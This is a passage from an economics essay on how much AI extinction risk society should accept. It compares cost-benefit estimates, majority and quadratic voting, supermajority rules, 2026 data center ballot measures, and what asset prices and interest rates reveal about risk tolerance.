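| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then runs 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

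These figures look too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones puts the value of a remaining life ten years from now at roughly 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years' income. The formula in the March 2025 version appears to count the spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both are counted in years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. It would be about 3.7% of GDP if the risk were 2% and spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk. The case for large spending therefore depends much more on how well safety work reduces the risk than the published range suggests.

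The simulations also vary the assumptions between runs, but everyone within a run is alike. A run with a low value of life and a run with a high one therefore describe two possible societies, not two groups who share one budget. In Example 2, the rich group accounts for 89% of what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk. A programme that removed this risk for 10% of everybody's income would pass the test easily, but it would charge a poor person $2,000 for something worth about $500 to them, and a middle-income person $4,000 for something worth about $2,400. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would pay large amounts to reduce the risk even if utility has no upper limit, but a model with a single planner also leaves open how to divide the bill.

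In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a specific list of measures against disasters that would kill at least five billion people, whether from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. They estimate that with these measures the United States could cut the risk of such a disaster over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years.

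Per American, the programme costs about $1,200 and is worth nearly $2,000. Under Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions, which include a cut of 0.5 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The cut in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. They defend it by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours, and the answer is a matter of judgement. They expect AI safety and governance to take a small part of the budget, up to $10 billion, with most of the money going to biological threats. The result therefore supports the package as a whole but is little help in deciding how much to spend on AI.

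They recommend cost-benefit analysis partly because it seldom requires citizens to pay much more than is in their own interest. This is true of the average citizen, but not of everyone. In Example 2, the poor group would pay about a fifth as much for safety as the middle group. If the programme were worth $2,000 to each person in the middle group, it would be worth about $400 to a poor person, so charging everyone $1,200 would leave the poor person worse off by their own standards. A tax that rose steeply with income would avoid this.

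Shulman and Thornley also show that countries face a free-rider problem. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cost-benefit test for the United States alone, although Americans would gain from it. It could pass easily for a coalition that shared the cost, because the benefits to every member would count. Each country would still prefer the others to pay.

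Some people would also pay to protect others, and Shulman and Thornley want to count this altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Among people alive today, someone who would pay for a neighbour's safety may also mind what the neighbour has to pay in tax, and counting only the first concern makes a programme look better than it is. This objection does not apply to future generations, because they would not pay for the refuges.

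## What pace of AI development would a majority choose?

A majority vote needs no common scale for people's stakes, because each person only says which of two options they prefer. But majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option wins. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Moon, 2010) explains that Arrow's theorem rules out a general solution, but that majority rule works if people's preferences have a certain shape.

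### The median voter theorem

The economist Duncan Black (1948) imagined a committee that votes on motions two at a time. Suppose the motions lie along a line, as years of AI use do. Preferences are single-peaked if each member has one favourite point on the line and, on either side of it, likes a motion less the further away it is. According to Black's median voter theorem, if preferences are single-peaked, the median of the members' favourite points beats every other motion.

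If m is the median ideal point and someone proposes a longer period, x, everyone whose ideal point is m or lower prefers m, because x is further above their ideal point. These people are at least half of the voters, and more than half if the number of voters is odd, so x cannot beat m. A shorter period cannot beat m either, because everyone whose ideal point is m or higher votes against it.

Preferences are single-peaked in both examples. Another year of AI use benefits a person as long as v, their value of a year of life, is below g/δ, which is 10. With γ of 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so it can cross 10 only once. Each additional year makes the person better off until that crossing and worse off afterward, so their peak is at the crossing. The rich group in Example 2 starts past it, so its peak is at zero years.

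The ideal points are 2.4, 4.5 and 40 years in Example 1, and 0, 4.5 and 11.5 years in Example 2. The majority therefore chooses the median, 4.5 years, in both examples, at a total risk of 4.4%. In Example 1, the utilitarian optimum of 5.4 years would lose to 4.5 years because both cautious groups would vote against the extra time. The 4.0 years that maximise total willingness to pay would also lose, because the groups with γ = 1 and γ = 2 want more.

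If society can only accept or reject AI, a majority accepts any risk below the median cutoff. For the three groups with cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%, the median is 4.9%, compared with a cutoff of 16.9% under the utilitarian sum. If the singularity also halves mortality, the median cutoff is 30% and the utilitarian cutoff is 87%.

### Why not take the average?

The median doesn't depend on how far the outer groups are from the middle. Suppose the most tolerant group in Example 1 wanted 400 years of AI use instead of 40, which would happen if its γ were about 0.9. The majority would still choose 4.5 years, but the mean of the ideal points would rise sharply.

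| | Median ideal point | Mean ideal point | Utilitarian optimum | Optimum for total willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4.5 years | 15.6 years | 5.4 years | 4.0 years |
| Example 1, most tolerant group wants 400 years | 4.5 | 135.6 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Example 2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0 |

The mean is a poor guide to anyone's welfare, even though it looks like a fair compromise. At 135.6 years, the total risk of extinction would be 74%. Even at 15.6 years, the three groups' expected utilities in Example 1 add up to 17.8, less than the total of 18 without AI.

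The mean goes wrong because it uses only people's ideal points, which don't measure how much each person gains by reaching them. The log-utility group would lose 0.5 units of expected utility by stopping after 5.4 years instead of 40, while the γ = 3 group would lose 1.7 units by continuing for 40 years instead of 2.4. The mean would be the utilitarian optimum if everyone's loss grew at the same rate with the square of the distance from their ideal point. The mean also does not maximise total willingness to pay. After 15.6 years, the log-utility group would pay about $4,700 a year for one more year of AI use, while the γ = 3 group would need more than $260,000 a year to accept it.

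Averaging also rewards exaggeration. The log-utility group could raise the mean to its own ideal of 40 years by claiming to want 113. Under majority rule, nobody can gain from such a claim, because overstating an ideal point already above the median doesn't move the median.

### When majority rule is efficient

The economist Howard Bowen worked out when a majority chooses the right amount of a public good. If taxes split the cost equally, each voter wants more of the good until another unit is worth no more to them than their share of its cost. The majority's choice therefore depends on the median voter's marginal willingness to pay, whereas Samuelson's optimum depends on the mean. The two amounts are the same if the median equals the mean at that point, as it does when people's valuations are spread symmetrically. Otherwise, voters may choose too much or too little, as the textbook chapter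 *Provision With Taxation* notes.

Nobody pays a tax in the examples, so the tax shares are equal, and people bear risk instead. The median net willingness to pay for another year is zero at 4.5 years, so the test is whether the mean is also zero there.

| | Most tolerant group | Median group | Most cautious group | Mean | Optimum for total willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | +$2,230 | 0 | −$3,490 | −$420 | 4.0 years |
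| Example 1, with γ = 2.5 instead of 3 | +$2,230 | 0 | −$1,550 | +$230 | 4.9 years |
| Example 2 | +$1,730 | 0 | −$41,490 | −$13,250 | 0 |

In Example 1, the strong objections of the most cautious group pull the mean money value below zero, so the majority uses AI for half a year too long by this standard. If that group had a γ of 2.5, the enthusiasts would outweigh it and the majority would stop too early. The direction of the error is hard to guess from a survey of ideal points. In Example 1, the ideal points are skewed towards long use, with a mean far above the median, but the money values are skewed towards caution.

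The error is largest in Example 2, where only incomes differ. Bergstrom (1981) points out in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* that an uneven distribution of income can make majority voting inefficient even if preferences are identical and tax shares equal. He proposes keeping the vote but basing taxes on income and other visible characteristics. In Example 2, such taxes would charge the poor for AI use and pay the rich for bearing the risk, which would be efficient but hard to defend to poor voters. They would do little in Example 1, because a tax office cannot see risk aversion. If society cares about utility instead of dollars, the majority's 4.5 years in Example 2 is much closer to the optimum than zero is.

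### When no option wins

The theorem can fail even if the only issue is the number of years of AI. Take the person with γ = 0.5 whose gains could outweigh the losses of 100 cautious people. The value they place on a year of life falls from 6 towards 2 as they get richer. At a risk of 2% a year, they prefer 12 years of AI to none, and none to six years. Six years is the worst of the three options for them, so their preferences don't have a single peak. Suppose a second person likes six years best and none least, and a third wants as little AI as possible. Majorities then prefer 12 years to none, none to six years, and six years to 12.

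Cycles become much more likely when people vote on several issues at once, such as the pace of AI, spending on safety and who gets the gains. The table shows each group's expected utility in Example 1 under three plans, each of which combines a pace with a yearly payment per person.

| Plan | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4.5 years, no payments | 6.17 | 6.08 | 6.02 |
| B: 2.4 years, γ = 1 pays γ = 2 $4,000 | 6.01 | 6.12 | 6.04 |
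| C: 3 years, γ = 2 pays γ = 3 $2,000 | 6.11 | 6.05 | 6.06 |

B beats A with the votes of the two cautious groups. C then beats B, because the log-utility group no longer has to pay and the γ = 3 group receives money. But A beats C with the votes of the first two groups, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the pace of AI.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) presents two basic results about such situations. Plott's theorem shows that an unbeatable option exists only under very special conditions, roughly when voters' ideal points balance one another in opposite directions around it. McKelvey's theorem shows that when no such option exists, some series of majority votes can typically lead from any policy to any other.

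Requiring a larger majority can prevent cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) give conditions under which no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite option. The conditions require a fairly smooth spread of opinion, which three solid blocs do not have. Any two of the blocs in the table have 67% of the vote, so the cycle would remain under a 64% rule.

### Who votes, and what they know

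The result of a majority vote depends on the median preference among those who vote. If 90% of the log-utility group in Example 1 voted and only 40% of each of the others did, the log-utility group would have 53% of the votes and the choice would rise from 4.5 to 40 years. In a real population, with many people between the groups, the shift would be smaller. The direction of the shift depends on the benefits AI brings. Older people vote at higher rates in many democracies, and in Jones's second model they accept much more risk than younger people if AI halves mortality, but hardly any more if it brings only growth. Children, future generations and people in other countries have no vote, though they would bear the risk.

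Electing representatives can move the result further from the median. Suppose nine voters are divided equally among three districts. A platform with two supporters in each of two districts, and none in the third, wins two of the three seats with the support of only four voters. Donors matter too. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI-industry networks of political committees spent $50.7 million on the 2026 American primaries. It also reports that their opponents have rich donors, and that the industry's networks cut back once they saw how unpopular AI was. Voters can also punish representatives who ignore them. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners who had approved a data center for Meta, according to *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*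 (WOWO, 2026).

A mistake shared by the whole median group carries through in full to the median, although a few voters with wild beliefs barely affect it. Suppose the γ = 2 group in Example 1 believes the annual risk is 0.5% when it is really 1%. It would vote for 11 years of AI use, and its choice would win because it is the median group. The real risk over those 11 years would be 10.4%, which would leave the group slightly worse off than without AI.

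### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting is meant to give more weight to people who care more about the outcome. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analyse a choice between two options in which people can buy any number of votes, including fractions, for the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. If every vote had the same price, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want a great many. Because each further vote costs more than the last, people eventually stop buying, and those with twice as much at stake buy twice as many.

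Suppose one person from each group in Example 2 votes on starting the AI, and each thinks an extra vote raises their chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. The rich person has $12,000 a year at stake, so an extra vote is worth $24 to them. The twelfth vote costs $23 and the thirteenth $25, so they buy 12.

| Consumption | Stake | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$1,500 | 1.5 for | $2.25 |
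| 1 | +$1,600 | 1.6 for | $2.56 |
| 3 | −$12,000 | 12 against | $144 |

AI loses by 8.9 votes, although two of the three people want it. Each person's votes are proportional to their stake, so quadratic voting reaches the same decision as adding up willingness to pay and has the same bias towards the rich. The advantage of quadratic voting is that exaggerating costs money, which gives people a reason to be honest.

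The reasoning assumes that everyone sees the same chance of changing the result, which Lalley and Weyl show is not quite true. If most people lean one way, the winning side's vote total settles near a fixed number regardless of the electorate's size, so a typical person buys only a tiny fraction of a vote. Someone on the other side with an extreme stake may then find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The probability that such a person exists is inversely proportional to the number of voters, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss therefore approaches zero as the electorate grows.

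That is good enough for a society that makes thousands of small decisions, but it is less reassuring for a single decision about extinction, because nobody could correct the rare mistake. The proof also assumes that people's stakes are independent of one another and lie within known limits, but one alarming news story can change millions of minds at once. Because people pay with their own money, the extremist would probably be a billionaire. A rich person can also save money by recruiting others, since ten votes cost a single buyer $100 but cost ten people who buy one each only $10 in total. However, *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites work by Weyl, who found the method somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud.

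Giving everyone the same budget of credits to spend across several issues removes the advantage of wealth. With 100 credits, a person who cares only about AI can cast ten votes on it, while someone who splits them equally among four issues can cast five on each. But credits measure how much a person cares about AI compared with other issues, not how much they stand to gain or lose. If AI were the only issue, everyone would spend their whole budget on it, and the result would be an ordinary majority vote.

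### Supermajorities and vetoes

A supermajority rule protects minorities by requiring more than a simple majority for a change. In Florida in 2024, about 57% voted for an abortion-rights amendment, which failed because it needed 60%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Voters approve most abortion-rights measures in flurry of ballot initiatives*. In Public First's September 2026 poll, 61% of Americans with an opinion chose a pause in AI development, which would be just enough under Florida's 60% rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

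The effect of a supermajority rule depends on what happens when no option reaches the threshold. Suppose society decides year by year and a change needs 75% support, which in the examples requires all three groups to agree.

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| AI stops unless 75% vote to continue | 2.4 years | 0 |
| AI continues unless 75% vote to stop | 40 years | 11.5 years |

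The same threshold can therefore produce a total risk of 2.4% or 33% in Example 1. Companies now develop AI without asking voters, so a supermajority requirement for new restrictions would have the effect shown in the last row.

There is a good argument for requiring a larger majority to go ahead than to wait, because extinction is irreversible and a society that waits can still change its mind. The argument is weaker if AI would save many lives, since waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime. Requiring a large majority also lets a small minority block development. Half of the respondents in the Australian survey refused a 1% risk despite the promised benefits, so a proposal to accept that risk could at best have tied in a simple vote.

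In the extreme case, every person has a veto, and society's cutoff is the lowest cutoff of any member, which is zero if even one person refuses all added risk. Someone who does not object strongly could also threaten a veto to get money from the rest. Vetoes for communities or countries are more practical, and some places have introduced them for the data centers that run AI. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by about two to one that the city must ask them before approving another data center (Common Dreams, *Small Wisconsin City Overwhelmingly Passes First-of-Its-Kind Measure Restricting AI Data Centers*, 2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a measure in Kansas that bans the data centers that use the most water for ten years unless the public votes to lift the ban.

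Such a veto can keep out noise, but if the company builds the data center somewhere else, the residents face the same risk of extinction as before. A veto over that risk would have to apply everywhere companies could build the AI.

### Votes on AI in 2025 and 2026

No country seems to have held a referendum on how fast to develop advanced AI, and no national legislature seems to have voted on a limit. The closest thing to a popular vote came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on dozens of local data center measures. WOWO cites a count of 47, with 44 results against data centers, one in favour and two undecided. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) calls these measures the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, and says they ranged from outright bans to rules about zoning and approval.

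The margins were large, with 87% voting for data center restrictions in Perry, Ohio. But according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), voters there worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. Someone who would accept a 30% risk of catastrophe might still vote against a noisy data center, so the results are weak evidence of people's risk cutoffs. Such votes could still slow AI development if enough places refused to host data centers.

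Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department could review it. The Senate and House versions were still in committee after the November election, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of parliament and peers have appealed to the prime minister to support a similar ban, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

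The European Parliament has voted on related questions. In March 2026 it backed a delay to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by 569 votes to 45, according to the Greek-language InfoCom's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026). That vote slowed regulation rather than AI development. In November it called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, according to the Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, but it is not binding and sets no pace for AI development.

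In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and governments. They argue that rival companies and countries would each do better by slowing down together if they could trust the others to do so, and that this trust depends on a witness whom all sides believe. If the organisers choose members by lottery and give them time to question experts, an assembly also avoids low turnout and reduces the danger of a misinformed median. But it has to be large enough to be representative. In Example 1, a random panel of nine people has a 29% chance of giving one of the two outer groups a majority, and so of choosing 2.4 or 40 years. With 101 people, the chance is below 0.1%.

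An assembly may be too slow to respond to a crisis. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could meet in advance and set limits within which officials may act quickly. A risk cutoff would be one such limit. In September 2026, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was still working out how to run community assemblies.

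## Whose tolerance do markets and company decisions reflect?

No country has adopted any of the rules described so far to govern AI. Companies decide how fast to develop it, using money from investors who expect a return. Financial markets combine people's attitudes to risk, and economists know the formula for ordinary risks to consumption. It is much less clear that the formula applies to the risk of extinction.

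### One investor in place of many

Economists who study asset prices often model investors as a single representative agent, who consumes everything the economy provides and whose choices would lead to the same prices as the choices of all the real investors together. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses such an agent and assumes complete markets, in which people can trade claims on consumption in every possible future. People then trade until no further exchange would benefit both sides, and the result is the same as if someone had maximised a weighted sum of everybody's utilities.

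In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson worked out how much risk such an agent would tolerate. His measure is absolute risk tolerance, which is a sum of money:

tᵢ = −uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uᵢ″(cᵢ).

An extra dollar is worth less to a person as they get richer, and tᵢ measures how slowly its worth falls. If tᵢ is $20,000, each extra dollar of consumption lowers the worth of the next by one part in 20,000. With constant γ, the formula becomes tᵢ = cᵢ/γᵢ, so someone who consumes $40,000 and has a γ of 2 has a tolerance of $20,000.

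Suppose total consumption falls slightly. If people have traded away all the risk they want to trade, the worth of a dollar rises by the same small fraction, k, for everyone. Otherwise someone who now needed money more could have bought insurance from someone who needed it less. For the worth of a dollar to rise by k, person i's consumption must fall by k × tᵢ. Total consumption therefore falls by k × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ). The representative agent must also value a dollar k more after this fall, so its tolerance is

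T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Absolute risk tolerances add up. If every γ is constant, dividing by total consumption gives the representative agent's own risk aversion, Γ:

1/Γ = s₁/γ₁ + s₂/γ₂ + … + sₙ/γₙ,

where sᵢ is person i's share of consumption. Γ is a harmonic mean of individual risk aversions, weighted by consumption or, if people consume in proportion to what they own, by wealth.

In Example 1, the groups have γ values of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose one person from each group consumes $40,000. Their tolerances are $40,000, $20,000 and $13,333, which add up to $73,333. Dividing their total consumption of $120,000 by this sum gives a Γ of 1.64. This is the harmonic mean of the three γ values, and it is lower than their ordinary mean of 2 because tolerant people take on more of the risk. If the three lost $1,100 between them, the people with γ values of 1, 2 and 3 would bear $600, $300 and $200 respectively.

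Converting Γ into a period of AI use requires an assumption beyond Wilson's result. The table assumes that the representative agent values a year of life at six years of consumption today, as each group in Example 1 does.

| Who owns the wealth in Example 1 | Representative risk aversion | Best period of AI use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group owns a third | 1.64 | 6.7 years | 6.4% |
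| The γ = 1 group owns 80%, the others 10% each | 1.13 | 19.6 years | 17.8% |
| The γ = 3 group owns 80%, the others 10% each | 2.40 | 3.3 years | 3.3% |

With equal wealth, the result is somewhat longer than the utilitarian 5.4 years and the majority's 4.5 years. If people's preferences stay the same but the most tolerant group owns most of the wealth, society accepts almost three times the risk.

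### Negishi weights

The representative agent maximises a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires of society. Harsanyi left the weights open, but the market determines them. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market maximises the sum in which each person's weight is one divided by how much an extra dollar is worth to that person. An extra dollar is worth little to the rich, so they get large weights.

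With γ = 2, the weight is the square of consumption. The groups in Example 2 consume 0.5, 1 and 3, so their weights are 0.25, 1 and 9, and a unit of utility counts 36 times as much for a rich person as for a poor one. These weights cancel the decline in the value of extra money as people get richer, so the weighted sum gives the same answer as unweighted willingness to pay, which is to have no AI.

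Some modellers choose Negishi weights because a planner who uses them sees no reason to move money from rich to poor and can concentrate on the policy in question. But the weights only describe the existing distribution of wealth. The same method would have produced weights to match the distribution under feudalism, and Negishi's proof doesn't show that weights chosen this way are fair.

Favouring the rich can either reduce or increase risk. It stops AI use in Example 2, but in Example 1, with a wealthy log-utility group, it prolongs AI use far beyond what the others want.

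Example 2 also shows why the assumption about the value of life matters. All three groups have a γ of 2, so the representative agent has a γ of 2 however they divide the wealth. But its value of a year of life is 14.9, the consumption-weighted average of the groups' values of 2.5, 6 and 20. A modeller who treated the groups as one person with their mean consumption of 1.5 would get 9.5 and recommend half a year of AI use rather than none.

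The figure of 6 holds up better in Example 1. If the log-utility group owns 80% of the wealth and the utility functions stay the same, the average value of a year of life is about 5.6 and the optimum is about 22 years instead of 19.6. But this agreement is partly luck, because it relies on values of life so low that hardly anyone holds them. The two poorer groups would each have 0.3 of average consumption, and at that level the formula values a year of life at 1.1 years of consumption for one group and 0.1 for the other.

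### Nobody can insure against extinction

Wilson's result depends on people sharing risks. A tolerant investor agrees to bear more of the loss in a recession, and in exchange a cautious one gives up some of the gains in a boom. After extinction there is no consumption to divide and nobody left to pay or be paid. The log-utility person in Example 1 can take $600 of a $1,100 loss but cannot take on part of other people's deaths. The trades that would justify using Γ therefore never happen for extinction risk.

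The trades that do happen could even leave cautious people worse off. In Example 1 everyone's consumption grows in the same proportion, whereas under Wilson's rule the log-utility group takes a larger share of any gains. If the groups shared consumption this way and society maximised the plain sum of their utilities, it would run the AI for 8.0 years. The log-utility group would then be 3.3 times as rich as today, and the others only 1.8 and 1.5 times. Their expected utilities would be 6.65, 5.96 and 5.79, compared with 6 for everybody without AI. The cautious groups would lose out because they had sold much of their claim to the growth for steadier consumption but still bore the full risk of extinction.

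Markets do not even share all of the consumption risk from AI. Founders and early investors hold much of the equity in AI companies, and ordinary savers cannot buy it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how this affects the price of the AI shares that savers can buy. Suppose a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI shares pay off in just this case, so they partly insure against losing one's job to AI. In the model, a 1% chance of such an advance each period makes the price of AI shares, relative to their dividends, roughly twice that of other shares. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of AI as well as enthusiasm for it. AI agents generated the body of the paper, and Chen reports in his own preface that Proposition 3, about savers who would block AI development,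 is incorrect as written because it needs a model without extinction risk. The argument about share prices does not depend on that proposition.

### What interest rates show

Interest rates may be a better guide to what investors expect than share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now. They save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save, so a high risk of extinction should push rates up too. In the simplest version,

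r = ρ + δ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the annual risk of extinction that people expect, and g is the growth in consumption they expect. With log utility, an impatience of 1% and no extinction risk, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define the effect of transformative AI that shares human goals, implies 31%.

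To test the link with growth, they collected yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. For a wider group of countries, they took long-term bond yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected. The inflation and growth forecasts come from a dataset of 89 countries. After adjusting for the risk that governments default, they compared changes in real interest rates with changes in expected growth. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 points, averaging 0.53.

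In the standard model, that average is an estimate of γ. If γ were really that low, society in the examples would run the AI until extinction was almost certain, because the value of a year of life would never reach 10. But Chow and colleagues put little trust in any particular estimate. The data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. Changes in expected growth explain at most about a tenth of the changes in interest rates, and errors in measuring expected growth tend to bias such estimates towards zero.

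The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and investment is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives and led them to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings show that people invest less when they expect to die early. Assuming they would do the same because everyone might die is an extrapolation.

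In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. The paper adds that the American ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of about 2.6% a year, but cautions against taking this calculation too seriously.

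Critics dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. People may save more now to buy those goods later, which could lower rates. Chow and colleagues accept that the link could break because of new goods or because people care strongly about keeping up with their neighbours. In the second case, growth that makes everyone richer would leave nobody more satisfied. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that competition for wealth can also raise rates well before transformative AI arrives, if the households that are wealthy at that point will control more of the automated labour.

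Recent bond prices are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a later version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) look at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, the releases made investors expect less growth or a lower risk of extinction.

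Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest another explanation, which is that AI makes government debt safer because faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, as long as Congress did not return the extra revenue through tax cuts. Andrews and Farboodi mention a further possibility, that AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares. Households that hold mostly safe bonds would then expect to be poorer even if the economy grew faster, and their demand for bonds would push yields down. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

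This last possibility also affects whose attitudes the interest rate reflects. If people could trade every risk, the rate would reflect everyone's attitudes in proportion to their wealth. In some models where they cannot, the rate depends on whichever household most wants to save.

### Belief, impatience and tolerance

Even if the simple formula were exactly right, one interest rate could not determine several unknowns. The following four societies all have a real rate of 4%.

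| Impatience | Expected annual risk of extinction | Risk aversion | Expected growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 0% | 2 | 1.5% | 4% |
| 2% | 0% | 1 | 2% | 4% |

Uncertainty about growth is a fifth unknown, because people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a value of γ. With a γ of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average model release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. With log utility, the same fall in yields would mean a 0.098-point drop in expected growth. They have to assume a degree of risk aversion to infer investors' beliefs, so the result can't be evidence of how risk-averse investors are.

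In Andrews and Farboodi's model, "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on prices, because an extra dollar is worthless both to the dead and to people who already have everything they could want. Comparing the prices of different assets can reveal what investors expect if humanity survives, but not how likely they think survival is. Suppose a bond pays $100 in ten years, and a share pays $100 on the same date only if growth has been fast. If the risk of extinction within ten years rises from zero to 10% and nothing else changes, both prices fall by a tenth, so their ratio stays the same.

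Even with more data, we could not infer people's risk cutoffs from interest rates. Suppose a person's utility changes from 7 − 1/c to 14 − 1/c. At today's average consumption, they now value a year of life at 13 years of consumption instead of 6, and they would want no AI use at all in either example. But an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before, so they save and borrow as before, and the interest rate does not move. Interest rates depend on how the value of an extra dollar changes over time, while a risk cutoff also depends on how much better it is to be alive than dead. The expected extinction risk, δ, also enters the interest rate formula in full, whether or not people find that risk acceptable.

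### When a few leaders decide

Investors do not choose the pace of AI directly. Growiec and Prettner think a few people, such as political leaders and the chief executives of leading AI companies, will probably decide whether to deploy transformative AI. They think these people's public statements and careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Humanity as a whole would then behave as if it were much less risk-averse than the average or median person, a situation they call "dictatorial". They suggest modeling this with a γ of 1 or less, which removes the ceiling on utility.

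In Example 1, a leader with log utility would run the AI for 40 years at a total risk of 33%, while a majority would choose 4.5 years at 4.4%. If several leaders can each go ahead without the others, the most tolerant one sets the risk for everyone. With the cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% from Jones's second model, society's effective cutoff would be 35%, whereas under a veto it would be the lowest, 1.9%. The problem gets worse as more companies become able to build the technology, because the highest cutoff among them is likely to rise.

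According to Growiec and Prettner, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10% to 25% in interviews and kept developing AI. This is the evidence for the leaders' tolerance. If each of them were choosing for the whole world, his cutoff would have to be at least as high as his estimate of the probability of doom.

Wealth makes this harder to explain. A person with γ = 2 who consumes $1 million a year would accept a risk of only 0.3% to double that, and no more than 0.6% for any amount of money, far below 10%. Someone equally rich with log utility would accept about 30% for a 55-fold increase. So the leaders may be unusually tolerant of risk, as Growiec and Prettner suspect. But a leader with ordinary tastes who expected AI to double the length of life could also accept a risk of about 25%, even with no use for more money.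 Others may care more about power or a place in history, which these formulas leave out, than about consumption.

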